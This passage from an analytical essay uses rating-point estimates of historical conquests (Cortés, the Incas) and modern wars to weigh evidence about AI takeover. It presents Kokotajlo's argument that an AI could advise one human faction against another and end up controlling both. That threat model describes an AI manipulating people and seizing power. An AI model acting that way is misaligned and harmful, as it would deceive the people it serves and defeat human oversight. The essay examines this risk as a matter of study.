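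By the final assault on the capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Even on the least favourable figures, the attackers were only about 230 rating points behind. Cortés never had to win a battle while outnumbered a thousand to one. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, accepts this and describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next fight. This resembles the gambler's ruin, where a small side with an advantage in each round grows by keeping what it wins.

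Historians would give the allies more of the credit. In a discussion of the talk, one reader cited Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* on the region's many mutually hostile peoples, who wanted help against one another and against the strongest local power. From the point of view of Tlaxcala, a city that joined Cortés, the war was a successful revolt in which some foreigners took part. The Spanish ruled for years through local nobles and existing tribute systems, and took a very long time to establish direct control. The Tlaxcalans misjudged what the Spanish would become once their common enemy was gone.

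The other objection is that disease weakened the empires. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, killing the emperor and his heir and setting off a civil war. In Mexico it arrived during the fighting. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's victories, and that even after losing 90% of their people, the empires would have vastly outnumbered the invaders. With m at 1, a 90% loss accounts for 400 of the 1,200 points. A critic answered that a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its leaders, harvests and ability to organise, so its strength falls by far more than 90%. That seems right for the Incas but is less clear for the Aztecs, whose capital still put up a fierce defence.

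These three are also the successes. Kokotajlo mentions perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other parties that wandered through the Americas, found little and starved. Few of them lost to an empire, so they don't show that such attacks usually failed, but three wins are still a small sample.

Kokotajlo concludes that an AI could advise one group of people in their conflict with another and end up in control of both, so it might not need a miraculous weapon or an army of robots. The conquests are better evidence for this than for any claim about fighting strength. They also suggest that divisions among people would matter more than the size of their combined armies, which may never fight on the same side.

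### What wars can't measure

Elo ratings work because the same players meet again and again. Arreguín-Toft's 200 wars cover two centuries and most of the world, yet Sonas used about as many games, 199, to estimate only how grandmasters score against amateurs. Countries also change between wars. Germany had a different army, government and weapons in 1939 than in 1914, so its results in one war are a poor guide to its rating in the next. Nobody can replay 1941 to find out whether the Axis had a 15% chance of winning, and its defeat is nearly as consistent with a chance of 1% or 40%.

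Wars are also a biased sample of conflicts. Countries mostly fight when both sides see some chance of gaining by it, and a hopelessly weak side often gives in first. Germany took Austria in 1938 without a battle, so it doesn't appear in lists of wars as a victory for the stronger side. Suppose that in 100 disputes between very unequal countries, the weaker side gives way in 70 and fights in 30, and that the stronger side wins 71.5% of the wars. The stronger side then gets what it wants in about 91 of the 100 disputes, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 410 points, compared with 160 for the wars alone. These numbers are invented, but it is fairly clear that the record of wars makes strength look less useful than it is.

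The most serious gap in the evidence is that all these wars were between people. Some armies had better weapons, training or experience, but their commanders all had human minds and could usually learn an opponent's methods within a few years, as both sides did in Vietnam. Wars can therefore help to estimate H, the value of a head start in force. For D, the advantage of a much more intelligent side, they provide evidence only from differences between human commanders, which are probably tiny compared with the difference AISafety.info illustrates by comparing people with chimpanzees.
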